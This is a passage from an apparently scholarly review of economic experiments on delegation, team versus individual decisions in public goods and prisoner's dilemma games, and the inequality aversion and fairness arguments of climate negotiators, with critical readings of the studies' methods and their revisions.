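The experiment and the main estimates are the same in all versions, but the interpretation changed. In the 2015 working paper, İriş and colleagues present the regret model before the results, as a theory that the experiment tests, and predict that delegates will cooperate less than solo players. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they still describe the finding as consistent with their model's prediction, and they say that delegation by itself causes "a small reduction" in contributions. In the 2019 article, they instead hypothesize that delegates will give the same as solo players, with or without messages. They offer regret afterwards as one possible explanation and move the details to an appendix. The abstract no longer mentions the small reduction, which is appropriate because the estimate was never significant. They also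 acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of messages from the effect of the teammates' presence.

In the description of the game, the best target for round 6 also changed, from 290 in the working paper to 190 in the article. The article is right, but the difference is small. If every team pays an equal share of 190, each can expect to keep about 48.0 dollars, against 47.5 if they all aim for 290. Both versions give a formula for the expected payoff at 190 that leaves out the chance of missing the target and still escaping the loss. That formula makes 290 look better, which may explain the working paper's entry.

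### One elected person who decides for everyone

Elections can have the opposite effect on cooperation. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (Hamman, Weber and Woon, 2011), groups of nine elected a single "allocator", who then set every member's contribution.

The 216 participants, mostly students in Pittsburgh, played a public goods game in groups of nine. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.15 tokens to every member of the group, so the giver lost 0.85 tokens and the group as a whole gained 0.35. In the first five rounds all players decided individually, and contributions fell from about 45% of the endowment to about 15%. For at least 15 more rounds, some groups continued to decide individually, while others elected an allocator before each round, knowing each candidate's average contribution in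 the first five.

Contributions sank to about 1% by round 20 without elections, but with an elected allocator the average never fell below 85% in the guaranteed rounds. Groups without an allocator that chatted online for 90 seconds before each round started well, but their contributions had fallen to about 13% by round 20.

The allocator could have exploited the position. The table lists the three outcomes Hamman and colleagues expected, with each player's earnings in tokens. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 100.

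| Allocator's decision | Allocator earns | Others earn | Share of all decisions | Allocator wins the next election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine give everything | 135 | 135 | 72.8% | 93.3% |
| All but the allocator give everything | 220 | 120 | 6.9% | 30% |
| Four give everything, the allocator and four allies nothing | 160 | 160 for allies, 60 for the rest | 3.4% | 60% |

Hamman and colleagues credit the result to how voters selected and removed allocators. In ten of the 16 groups with elections, voters began by choosing the member who had given most when deciding alone. Allocators who had been among the middle or highest contributors made the whole group give everything in about 80% of their decisions, compared with 17% for the lowest contributors. The two groups that did worst had both started by electing their lowest contributor. In one of them, the allocator proposed over chat that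 five members give nothing and benefit from the other four's contributions, and kept winning elections because those five were a majority.

### One delegate for each rival group

Kocher, Tan and Yu (2018) also used a public goods game with nine players, but split them into three teams that each elected a delegate. The delegates simultaneously decided how much their own teams would give to a good that benefited all nine players. According to İriş and colleagues, voters tended to choose delegates who made every teammate contribute the same amount, but contributions fell over time because some teams gave more than others. An earlier version of the study, *Delegation in the provision of global public goods* (2014), rules out exploitation within teams as the cause, and attributes the inefficiency to the combination of several decision-makers and people who care how they fare relative to others.

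The payoffs in Hamman's experiment show why the number of delegates matters so much. If one allocator makes all nine members give one more token each, every member loses 1 and gets back 9 × 0.15, or 1.35. If a delegate makes a team of three do the same, every member of the team loses 1 and gets back only 0.45. A delegate entirely loyal to the team should therefore contribute nothing, while an allocator entirely loyal to the whole group should contribute everything. Giving would benefit a team only if it had at least seven of the nine members.

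In the collective-risk game, the difference comes from uncertainty about what others will do as well as from incentives. A single delegate for all 12 students in the Korean experiment, facing a 75% risk and a target of 240, would pay 240, and each team would keep 60 instead of an expected 39. Four separate delegates may all want that result and still fail to reach it because none of them knows what the other three will pay.

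Voters' best choice also depends on how many delegates are elected. In Hamman's groups, voters could expect a generous candidate to make everybody give generously. A team that elects a generous delegate to bargain with rival teams may instead contribute more than its share. İriş and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economists Wolfgang Habla and Ralph Winkler (2016), in which voters may do best by choosing someone who values the common good less than they do, so that others provide more of it.

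Removal from office also works differently, because an allocator who exploits the group harms people who can vote against them in the next round, while a summit delegate who free-rides harms other constituencies and benefits their own voters. This fits the 2016 experiment, where voters kept representatives who had paid little.

### A decision-maker whom nobody elected

Hamman's result might come from giving one person power, from the elections, or from both. *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game* (Camera, Charness and colleagues, 2025) tested power without elections on 180 undergraduates at Chapman University in California. Groups of four contributed to a common pot, and the computer picked one member at random as administrator. The administrator could invest the pot, which returned half its value to each of the four, or take all of it. If everyone had put in their full 10 points, investing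 gave each player 20, while taking the pot gave the administrator 40 and the others nothing.

Groups with an administrator were less efficient than groups that played an ordinary public goods game. Greed alone does not explain the administrators' choices, since they were less likely to take the pot when it was larger. Contributions rose after rounds in which the administrator had invested. Administrators also invested more often when taking the money was described as the default plan and investing it as sharing.

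The comparison with Hamman's experiment is loose, because Hamman's elected allocators could also force others to pay, whereas Camera's administrators could only spend what people had volunteered. Still, Camera and colleagues show that having a single decision-maker isn't enough to solve the problem.

States also can't count on having an allocator, since each would have to agree to obey one. In a second experiment by Hamman and colleagues, each player chose every round whether to join the scheme and accept the allocator's decision or stay outside and decide alone. Players who stayed outside still benefited from whatever the others gave. Without communication, few joined, and groups gave 11.4% of their endowments. When players could chat beforehand, groups gave 60% on average, but only three of the six groups contributed fully in most rounds.

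## Teams compared with individuals

In some delegations, several people have to agree on one position, instead of one delegate deciding after hearing from teammates. Psychologists and economists study this by having a team play the same game as an individual and make one joint decision. Each member usually earns as much as a single player would for the same result, so each person has the same amount at stake.

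### Groups against groups

Social psychologists found that two groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other cooperate less than two individuals do, a difference they call the discontinuity effect. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games where both sides gain from cooperating but each can gain more at the other's expense, and found that groups were generally more competitive.

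Sauermann and Glassmann (2014), in *Restraining free-riders*, summarise three proposed reasons why groups cooperate less than individuals. The fear explanation is that people may expect groups to be competitive and defect to protect themselves. Groups may also be greedier, because outsiders can't tell which members wanted the selfish choice, and because members can encourage one another to put their shared interest first.

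Fear and greed can both lead a player to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a greedy player who expects the other to cooperate will defect to earn 5 instead of 3, while a fearful player who expects the other to defect will do the same to earn 1 instead of 0.

To separate these causes, Wildschut and colleagues looked at which conditions had a larger gap between groups and individuals. The last column gives a possible interpretation of each result.

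| The gap was larger when | Than when | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose freely, or the experimenter made it cooperate | The experimenter made the opponent reciprocate | Greed pays against an opponent who always cooperates, but not against one who hits back |
| Members made one joint decision | Each member decided separately | A joint decision gives each member cover |
| Participants could communicate freely | They could not | Members can encourage one another to be selfish |
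| The conflict of interest was severe | It was mild | Defecting gains more, or trusting the other side costs more |

The result for opponents who always cooperated is the best evidence for greed, because a group has little to fear from such an opponent once it has noticed the pattern. Each of the four conditions was related to the size of the gap even after Wildschut and colleagues controlled for the other three. But the studies they compared may also have differed in ways they did not measure.

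### The claim that teams are more rational

*Teams Punish Less* (Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) summarises a review of a wider set of games by the economists Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter (2012), who similarly concluded that teams usually play closer than individuals to what game theory predicts for selfish players. Charness and Sutter gave three reasons: teams pool what their members know, think through the other side's likely response in more detail, and care more about their own earnings and less about fairness.

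Teams offer less than individuals do in the ultimatum game. They also send less money in trust games, where a player can give money to another player in the hope of getting some back.

But whether team members meet face to face seems to affect how generous the team is. In 1997, Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied teams of two who met face to face and played a dictator game, in which one side divides a sum and the other has no say. The more generous member had more influence on the decision. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Sutter later ran the game with anonymous teams of three on a computer network. These teams gave less than individuals, and the most selfish member had the most influence. In a game about wages and effort, Kocher and Sutter found that anonymous teams were less generous than individuals and face-to-face teams were more generous. Real delegations usually meet face to face,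 so the anonymous experiments may overstate how selfish delegations would be.

The three reasons can also lead to different choices. When two players meet only once, caring about money and thinking carefully both lead to defection, but when they meet repeatedly, a careful player may see that cooperation earns more.

### Public goods games

Two German experiments, one by Sauermann and Glassmann in Cologne and one by Auerswald and colleagues in Mannheim, compared teams with individuals in almost the same public goods game and got different results. Four players formed a group, and each player had 20 tokens a round. A player was either one student or a team of three. Teammates were anonymous and could not talk, but they saw one another's proposed contributions and could revise them until two (under majority rule) or all three (under unanimity) had entered the same number.

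| | Cologne | Mannheim, without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 344 | 280 |
| Rounds | 15 | 10 |
| Return to each player per token contributed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Groups of individuals / majority teams / unanimity teams | 14 / 12 / 12 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
| Average contribution, individuals | 13.19 | 7.56 |
| Average contribution, majority teams | 12.79 | 8.98 |
| Average contribution, unanimity teams | 10.41 | 9.76 |

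A purely selfish player would give nothing in either version, so Charness and Sutter's summary implies that teams should give less than individuals, as Auerswald and colleagues also expected. In Cologne only the unanimity teams gave clearly less, while in Mannheim both kinds of team gave more.

The Cologne experiment's results also don't fit the idea that teams are selfish because members can avoid blame. Avoiding blame is easier under majority rule, where a member might have voted against the selfish choice and lost, than under unanimity, where everyone must have backed it. If being able to avoid blame made people selfish, individuals should give the most and majority teams the least. Instead, majority teams gave about as much as individuals, and unanimity teams gave the least.

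Sauermann and Glassmann think that selfish people are more stubborn and that a veto lets them use their stubbornness. They compared each team's contribution with its members' first votes. Under majority rule, only the member with the middle vote had a significant influence. Majorities overruled a more generous member 266 times and a more selfish one 317 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Under unanimity, the middle member still mattered most, but the least generous member also had a significant influence, which was larger than the most generous member's.

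However, the evidence for a unanimity effect is not strong. The difference between unanimity teams and individuals in Cologne has a p-value of 0.08 over all 15 rounds, and a test of all three conditions together gives 0.153. In Mannheim, unanimity teams gave 2.2 tokens more than individuals, but in Cologne they gave 2.8 fewer.

A difference in the rules may explain part of this. In Cologne, teams voted until they agreed, so a stubborn member lost only time by holding out. In Mannheim, a team that failed to agree after ten attempts earned nothing for that round, and the computer copied another team's contribution for it. This rule gave members who cared mostly about money a reason to compromise. But each condition had so few groups that both results may also be due to chance.

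In the 2013 working paper, Auerswald and colleagues say that teams contribute "significantly more" than individuals. They estimate a difference of 1.5 tokens, or about 20%, which is significant only at the 10% level (standard error 0.87). In the published article, *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment* (2018), they claim only that unanimity teams contribute "slightly more".

Auerswald and colleagues suggest two reasons why teams might give more, one of which is that voting can favour generous members. If three people would give 0, 15 and 15 on their own, their average is 10, but as a team deciding by majority they give 15. In the round the students played alone before joining teams, the median contribution was 10, slightly above the average of about 9.3, so voting could account for a small difference.

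The other explanation is that people want their teammates to think well of them. The team members' first proposals averaged 12.3 tokens, about 3 more than they had given alone. Auerswald and colleagues call this strong evidence for this explanation. But the students who stayed on their own also raised their contributions, from 8.95 in the one-off game to 11.1 in the first round of the repeated game. Less than 1 token of the team members' increase might therefore be due to having teammates.

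### Teams that can punish

The Mannheim students then played ten more rounds, with new teammates for those in teams. After seeing the contributions in each round, players could now pay 1 token to make another player lose 3. Punishing costs money and brings no direct gain, so game theory predicts that a purely selfish player never punishes in a game with a known last round.

| Average per round | Individuals | Teams |
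|---|---|---|
| Contribution without punishment | 7.56 | 9.37 |
| Contribution with punishment | 14.89 | 15.60 |
| Tokens each player spent on punishing | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Earnings without punishment | 24.54 | 25.32 |
| Earnings with punishment | 24.51 | 26.95 |

When punishment was available, contributions rose by 7.3 tokens among individuals and by 6.2 among teams, so the effect of punishment seems to carry over from individuals to teams. Because the rounds with punishment always came second, some of the increase may be due to the fresh start between the two sets of rounds.

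Teams spent about half as much on punishment as individuals did, which explains most of the difference in earnings. Every token spent on punishment removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Individuals therefore lost about 4.4 tokens each per round, enough to cancel everything they gained from higher contributions, while teams lost about 2.2. Teams earned more, but the difference is not statistically significant once Auerswald and colleagues control for how much the players gave in the one-off game.

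The lower punishment fits Charness and Sutter's summary, but it could have a cause other than better reasoning. Auerswald and colleagues (2018) suggest that reaching agreement removes extreme preferences. If one member wants to spend 5 tokens on punishing someone and the other two want to spend nothing, a majority team spends nothing, while the same three people playing alone would spend 5 tokens in total. Auerswald and colleagues attribute the significant reduction to unanimity teams, which also less often punished players who had contributed their share or more (anti-social punishment).

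Because the teams played only against other teams, the experiment can't show whether teams are reluctant to punish or people are reluctant to punish teams. Auerswald and colleagues suggest matching teams with individuals to find out. Teams don't always punish less than individuals. In another repeated public goods game, they punished low contributors more often and sustained more cooperation, and less of their punishment went to the wrong players.

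In these ten rounds, players had no separate stage in which to retaliate against a punisher. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, allowed counter-punishment and found that the option to punish had only modest effects, both for individuals and for teams of three that discussed their decisions. This design is closer to international sanctions, because a state that faces trade restrictions can usually respond with its own.

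### Sharing a resource that can run out

Teams may plan better than individuals and still get worse results when they compete. Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans (2009) tested planning and competition separately in *The tragedy of the commons revisited*. In one part of the experiment, individuals and teams of three made decisions over time without interacting with other players. In the other, they harvested from a pool shared with rivals, where taking more early on left less for later.

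Teams planned further ahead and made better decisions than individuals when they had no rivals, but were more competitive when they did. Teams that decided by majority rule used the shared pool less efficiently than individuals. Teams that had to decide unanimously used it more efficiently than individuals at first, but became more competitive as they repeated the game.

Planning ahead can make a player take more when there are rivals. Suppose a fish left in a pond today becomes 1.2 fish tomorrow. A sole owner of the pond does better to leave it there. If four people share the pond and expect to divide tomorrow's catch equally, each gets only 0.3 of a fish from leaving one behind, so a selfish planner catches it today. Everyone would be better off if all four waited, but none gains by waiting alone.

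Gillet and colleagues attribute the poor results of majority teams to the member with the middle preference, who abandoned it in early rounds when the pool was shrinking. In Cologne, by contrast, the middle member's first vote largely determined the team's contribution. Majority rule doesn't guarantee a moderate result, because the middle member may change position under pressure.

These results fit the idea that teams are better than individuals at pursuing their own interests, but the word "rational" can be misleading here because better planning by each team didn't lead to better use of the pool.

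### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Greater attention to money can make teams more cooperative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, a game might again have payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, with a 75% chance of another round after each one, so that it lasts four rounds on average.

Suppose some opponents always defect, while others cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The table gives a player's average earnings over the whole game.

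| Player's strategy | Against an opponent who cooperates until crossed | Against an opponent who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until crossed | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Cooperating costs 1 if the opponent always defects and gains 4 if the opponent reciprocates. A player who cares only about money should therefore cooperate if they expect at least one opponent in five to reciprocate. In a single-round game, the same player should always defect.

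This may explain why teams can be less cooperative than individuals in a single encounter but more cooperative in a long relationship. It also fits Wildschut and colleagues' finding that the gap between groups and individuals was smaller when opponents reciprocated. But selfish teams won't necessarily cooperate. By this calculation, defecting is the better choice for a team that expects fewer than one opponent in five to reciprocate.

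A known last round makes cooperation harder to explain. A selfish player defects in the last round because the opponent can't retaliate afterward. If both players know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument applies all the way back to the first. Players who cooperate early may do so because they doubt that their opponents will follow the argument that far.

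John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) compared pairs with individuals in games of this kind. The pairs cooperated less than individuals in the first game, as the psychologists' work would suggest, but they soon cooperated as much or more in later games.

Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared pairs with individuals in games that had no known last round and in which each side could see what the other had done. The pairs learned to cooperate faster, and their cooperation was more stable.

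Having a silent partner was not enough to produce this result. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games* (2022), the manuscript of the same study, Cooper and Kagel describe a condition in which one member of each pair made every decision and the other could only watch. The players who decided behaved much like individuals. The Korean delegates whose teammates sat in another room and couldn't message them also gave about as much as solo players.

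Talking and deciding together seem to matter more, although their effect depends on the game. Wildschut and colleagues found that groups were more competitive than individuals, and that the gap was larger with joint decisions and free communication. In Cooper and Kagel's repeated games, discussion and joint decisions made pairs more cooperative. One reading is that discussion helps a team work out what pays, which may be defection in one game and cooperation in another.

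### What teams say to each other

Researchers who study individuals usually have to infer people's reasons from their choices. Cooper and Kagel studied pairs, so they could read what the two members wrote to each other before deciding. They compared these discussions with the results of a standard statistical method, which estimates how many players use each strategy on a list of possible ones. The strategies in the discussions differed from those the method identified, and Cooper and Kagel attributed this to improvisation.

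That is a reason to be cautious about the table above, because real teams may not follow a fixed rule such as "cooperate until crossed". Recorded discussions between teammates could also help distinguish extortioners from cautious cooperators in the climate game, though people may not write down every motive.

In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents talk freely to each other in prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds. Between 95% and 100% of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round, which leaves almost no room for a difference between them.

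The opponents talked mostly about how much more they could both earn by cooperating and said little about punishing defection. A side that defected early in a game typically had to compensate the other before cooperation could resume. With the payoffs used here, a side that had earned 5 by defecting while the other earned 0 could cooperate in the next round while the other defected. Each side would then have earned 5 over the two rounds, compared with 6 if both had cooperated throughout.

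Talking with their opponents helped both pairs and individuals in these games, but it doesn't make promises binding, so a player can still gain by defecting in the last round.

### Teams and the collective-risk game

The results from prisoner's dilemmas don't carry over directly to the collective-risk game, where a selfish player's best contribution depends on what the others are likely to give. A team that reasons better than an individual could therefore contribute what a group close to its target still needs, but it could also realize sooner that the others will make up the difference if it gives less.

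## Climate negotiators' aversion to unequal payoffs

The delegates and teams in the experiments so far were nearly all students. In 2007, for *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt wrote to about 1,480 people who had worked on international climate policy, and 116 took part online. Of these, 74% worked for national governments and 71% had attended a UN climate conference or a preparatory meeting. Some had only been observers, so "negotiators" is a slightly loose name for them.

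Each participant chose, without bargaining, between ways of dividing money with another, anonymous participant. Dannenberg and colleagues used these choices to measure inequality aversion.

### The model and the two lists of choices

The measure comes from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999). When two people divide money, the model gives the value that one of them places on the result as

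own money − α × (how far they are behind the other) − β × (how far they are ahead of the other)

Alpha (α) is how much a person minds each dollar of being behind, and beta (β) is how much they mind each dollar of being ahead. A selfish person has zero for both. With more than two people, the model averages the gaps over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, because someone with a higher β would throw away their own money to reduce a lead. They also assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β).

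To measure β, Dannenberg and colleagues gave each participant a list of 22 choices between two options. One option was always $200 for the participant and nothing for the other person. The other was an equal split, which rose in steps of $10 from nothing to $210 each. A selfish person would keep the $200 until the equal split reached $200 each.

Suppose someone keeps $200 and leaves the other person nothing when the alternative is $80 each, but takes the equal split when it reaches $90 each. Being $200 ahead reduces the value of the unequal option to 200 − 200β for this person. They preferred it to $80 each, so its value is at least 80 and β is at most 0.60. They preferred $90 each to it, so its value is at most 90 and β is at least 0.55. Dannenberg and colleagues used the midpoint of such ranges.

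The list for α worked the same way. One option always gave each person $40. The second option divided $200, equally at first and then increasingly in the other person's favour, until the participant got $2 and the other person $198. A selfish participant accepts any share above $40. One who accepts $66.60 when the other person gets $133.40, but prefers $40 each to getting $57 when the other person gets $143, has an α between about 0.20 and 0.40.

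### Negotiators and students

Dannenberg and colleagues had already given students essentially the same choices. The table shows the average results and the amounts, calculated from the model, at which a person with exactly those averages would switch.

| | Negotiators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.368 | 0.090 |
| Smallest share of $200 this person accepts instead of $40 each | $65 | $49 |
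| Average β | 0.590 | 0.355 |
| Smallest equal split this person accepts instead of $200 and nothing | $82 each | $129 each |

Both differences between negotiators and students are highly significant. But more than 60% of the negotiators had an α of zero, meaning they didn't mind being behind. A minority who minded a lot pulled up the average.

Dannenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. One is education, because economists often behave more selfishly than others in experiments. More than 60% of the students were in economics or business, compared with about 8% of the negotiators. The researchers couldn't test this directly because the two samples had too little in common.

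A rough calculation suggests that field of study can't explain the whole gap in β. It would do so only if economists had an average β of about 0.17 and everyone else about 0.63. Among the negotiators, economists' β was only 0.03 lower than that of natural scientists and others, after allowing for characteristics such as age and region (standard error 0.115). However, this estimate is based on about eight economists, and economists who go into climate policy may differ from economics students.

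The students were also more used to experiments. About 69% had taken part in one before, and people may become more selfish with practice. The third reason is that the payment was a much smaller part of an official's income than of a student's. Students earned about €6 on average, and negotiators could expect $8.63 for half an hour.

The cost of a generous choice was smaller still. Dannenberg and colleagues paid only ten randomly drawn people, matched in pairs. For each pair, they drew one of the two lists, one of its 22 choices and the person whose decision would count. With the 100 participants they had announced, each choice had a 1 in 880 chance of being carried out. A negotiator who chose $90 for each person instead of $200 for themselves therefore gave up about 13 cents on average. That low cost made it easy to be fair, even though Dannenberg and colleagues told participants to treat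 every choice as if it were the real one.

### Who answered, and whose answers counted

Only 8% of the people the three researchers invited took part, and those who did may care more about fairness than those who didn't. Two of the researchers, Vogt and Sturm, later raised this problem themselves in *Implications of Inequality Aversion for International Climate Policy* (2011). They called the average β exceptionally high and suspected that the sample contained too many strongly fairness-minded negotiators. They could hardly imagine that countries in climate talks behave as if their β were above 0.5.

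Dannenberg and colleagues also had to discard many answers. They counted a participant as consistent on a list only if the person switched options once, at a point that fits the model. Someone who takes $90 each over the $200 but then refuses $100 each can't be following the model. This left 62 participants who were consistent on the list for α, 76 on the list for β, and only 50 on both.

The rule excluded people from some regions much more often than from others. Participants from Africa made up 27% of the full sample of 116 but 10% of the 50 who were consistent on both lists, while the share from Europe rose from 38% to 54%. The averages therefore describe Europeans better than they describe other negotiators. Dannenberg and colleagues think Europeans may be more familiar with such artificial choices.

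### Fairness or a larger total

The choices also do not separate a dislike of inequality from a wish to see more money paid out in total. The $200 option pays out more in total than any equal split below $100 each, and less than any equal split above it. Someone who cares only about the total therefore switches at $100 or $110 each and gets a β of about 0.5, despite not caring about equality.

Concern for the total payout has the opposite effect on α, making it look lower. Taking $40 each pays out $80 in total, whereas the unequal option always pays out $200. Someone who cares about the total will therefore accept a poor share so that the other person gets a large one, and will look as if they don't mind being behind. Those who accept less than $28.60 fall outside the model and count as inconsistent. Concern for the total could therefore produce the low α and part of the high β in this experiment.

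The list for α also has no proposer. In an ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a low offer may be angry with the proposer, but here nobody had made an offer. Dannenberg and colleagues removed this motive to isolate the dislike of inequality. Vogt and Sturm later doubted that the low α was a correct measure because this motive was missing. The experiment can't show whether policymakers reject low offers from a real opponent.

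Only nine of the 50 participants who were consistent on both lists fit Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β. Vogt and Sturm point out that most other evidence supports the assumption.

### What changed in the 2010 article

The abstract of *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt, 2010) no longer mentions students. The fullest account of the later version is in Astrid Dannenberg's doctoral dissertation, *On the Provision of Global Public Goods* (2011), which reports that a second round in May 2009 raised the number of participants to 155.

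| | 2007 working paper | 2011 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 1,480 | About 2,000 |
| People who took part | 116 | 155 |
| Consistent on both lists | 50 | 69 |
| Average α | 0.368 | 0.394 |
| Average β | 0.590 | 0.561 |
| Average α, developing countries (G77) / others | 0.454 / 0.302 | 0.472 / 0.333 |
| Average β, developing countries (G77) / others | 0.640 / 0.556 | 0.603 / 0.535 |

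The student comparison remains in the dissertation only as a footnote. Dannenberg writes that students were significantly less averse to inequality than the negotiators, and she adds age to the possible reasons, since the negotiators were older. She also notes that the experimenters knew who the negotiators were, so some may have shared more to protect their reputations.

In 2007 the researchers wrote that negotiators were averse to a considerable extent both to being behind and to being ahead. In 2010 they wrote this only about being ahead and called the aversion to being behind "moderate". The average α, which measures aversion to being behind, had risen slightly, so the data didn't require this change. The new wording is still better, because the median α was zero.

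The explanation of the regional results also changed between the working paper and the article. In both, negotiators from the EU and from the G8, a group of large industrial countries, did not differ significantly from the rest. The working paper takes this as support for the idea that aversion to inequality is "hard-wired" and owes little to culture or income. The article concludes that countries take different positions on climate policy because of their national interests, not because they care about fairness to different degrees.

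Neither conclusion follows from the choices alone. The experiment did not measure national interests, so the later explanation is reached by elimination and would need good evidence that the regions are alike. Negotiators from developing countries had an average α about 50% higher than the others in 2007 and about 40% higher in the larger sample. These differences are significant only at the 10% level, but the samples are so small that the tests could easily miss a real difference.

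Dannenberg shows that the 155 participants came from roughly the same regions as the delegates to the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but only 10% of the 69 who were consistent on both lists were African, compared with 20% of the delegates. She also points out that differences between countries tend to disappear when researchers compare people with a common background, such as students or business people. Climate officials may therefore resemble one another more than they resemble the populations they come from.

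### When inequality aversion leads to cooperation

Dannenberg and colleagues used the model to work out what these values mean for a public goods game. Suppose that each euro contributed returns an amount *a* to every player, and that all the others are contributing equally. A player who holds back a euro gains 1 − *a* in money but ends up a euro ahead of everyone else, which costs them β. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if

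*a* > 1 − β

A player with the average β of 0.590 would contribute only if the return were above 0.41. That player would contribute in the Cologne experiment, where the return was 0.5, if the others did too, but would refuse in Mannheim, where the return of 0.4 was just below the threshold.

The players must also be able to put up with those who never contribute. If *k* of *n* players are free-riders of this kind, the others can keep contributing as long as

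*k* / (*n* − 1) < (*a* + β − 1) / (α + β)

With six players, a return of 0.7, α at 0.368 and β at 0.590, five players can go on contributing if one free-rides, but cooperation breaks down if two do. The left-hand side is 0.2 with one free-rider and 0.4 with two, while the right-hand side is about 0.30. If α were 1, the right-hand side would be 0.18 and a single free-rider would be enough to end cooperation, because people who strongly dislike earning less than others find it harder to keep contributing when someone else doesn't.

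In 2007, Dannenberg and colleagues applied the first condition to the United States. They speculated that the Clinton administration saw a high enough return in climate policy to take part in a treaty, and that the Bush administration did not. They had no measurements of the return either government saw.

The threshold is also harder to reach in a larger group. For each of six equal players to get a return of 0.41, a euro of effort must yield about €2.50 in total benefits. With 190 equal countries, it would have to yield about €78.

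Whether β predicts cooperation at all is also uncertain. Dannenberg and colleagues had found that students with a higher β cooperated significantly more often in a public goods game, but they had told the players about each other's inequality aversion beforehand. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann found that the model worked for the group as a whole but not for individuals. By 2011, Dannenberg's impression of the evidence was that individuals don't reliably behave as the model predicts from one game to the next.

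Real countries differ in wealth, in the damage they expect and in what it costs them to cut emissions. Vogt and Sturm adapted the model to allow for this, using costs and benefits from William Nordhaus's economic model of the climate. For the period up to 2055, they estimated that an efficient global policy would bring the United States $90 billion in benefits for $149 billion in costs. A selfish government would refuse to contribute. With the values of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt had derived from ultimatum games, a government averse to inequality would contribute if its benefits were above $125 billion, so the United States would still refuse, as would China and Russia.

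These results assume the most favourable case, in which the country ends up better off than all the others. With the negotiators' own averages, the same formula lowers the threshold for the United States to about $75 billion, and China is the only country whose contribution Vogt and Sturm could rule out. In this model, the United States' decision therefore depends on whether its government has the same preferences as the 8% of negotiators who answered the invitation.

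### What negotiators expected of their delegations

A government may not share its negotiators' preferences. After each list, Dannenberg and colleagues asked participants to imagine a group of their country's representatives at a climate conference making the same decisions, and to say whether the group would take more money for itself than the participant had, the same amount, or less. The table combines the answers in Dannenberg's larger sample.

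| The delegation would take | List for α (82 people) | List for β (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More than I did | 26% | 37% |
| The same | 50% | 29% |
| Less than I did | 7% | 14% |
| Don't know | 17% | 20% |

Few participants expected their delegation to choose more fairly than they had. Many of the 50% who expected their delegation to make the same choice on the list for α had an α of zero. They had already taken as much as the list allowed, so their delegation couldn't have taken more. Participants with an above-average dislike of being behind mostly expected their delegation to mind it less.

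From these answers, the researchers conclude that negotiators' own inequality aversion is an upper limit on their governments'. That goes too far, because the answers are guesses about a hypothetical decision, and people may flatter themselves when they compare their own choices with their colleagues'. On the list for β, one person in seven thought the delegation would be more generous than they were themselves. The question was also about a group of representatives, whereas a real delegation takes instructions from ministers who aren't in the room.

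In the 2007 sample, people who had never attended a climate conference were less likely to expect the delegation to take more than they themselves had on the list for α, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Those who had attended one may know their delegations better, or may be more cynical.

The studies of teams don't settle who is right, because a team's generosity seemed to depend on whether its members met face to face.

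### Fairness rules and what they cost

Even negotiators who care about equality have to agree on what should be equal. Suppose two people must divide $30, and one of them already has $10 while the other has nothing. They can take $15 each, or the first can take $10 and the second $20, so that both end up with $20. The person who already has $10 gains by calling the first division fair, and the other gains by defending the second.

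Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, examined whether countries choose their fairness arguments in this way. They published the article in 2010, but the data came from an e-mail survey in 2004. They contacted about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 responded. The respondents judged how strongly the EU, the developing countries including China, Russia and the United States each supported four rules for sharing the burden:

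- **Equal emissions per person:** a country with 4% of the world's population gets 4% of the emission rights.
- **Equal percentage cuts:** a country with 20% of current emissions gets 20% of the rights.
- **Polluter pays:** a country with 20% of emissions bears 20% of the cost of cutting them.
- **Ability to pay:** a country with 25% of world income bears 25% of the cost.

Lange and colleagues then estimated what each rule would cost each party in 2020 if the world cut its emissions to 15% below the level projected for that year.

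| | Cheapest rule | Most expensive rules | Rule that most respondents thought it supported strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Polluter pays | Equal emissions per person | Polluter pays (78%) |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts | Equal emissions per person | Equal percentage cuts (54%) |
| Developing countries and China | Equal emissions per person | Polluter pays, ability to pay | Ability to pay (66%) |
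| United States | Ability to pay | Equal emissions per person | Equal percentage cuts (61%) |

Lange and colleagues conclude that costs can explain which rules respondents thought each party supported. This explanation fits the EU and Russia well. But respondents thought the developing countries supported the ability-to-pay rule most, although it was among the most expensive for them, and only 30% of respondents thought the United States strongly supported the rule that was cheapest for it.

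Lange and colleagues have an explanation for both exceptions. The ability-to-pay rule was cheap for the United States and expensive for developing countries only because developing economies would grow so fast by 2020, but respondents may have been thinking of incomes in 2004. The polluter-pays rule would cost developing countries less if it counted emissions since 1860. These explanations are plausible, but they change how costs are measured after the answers are known, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

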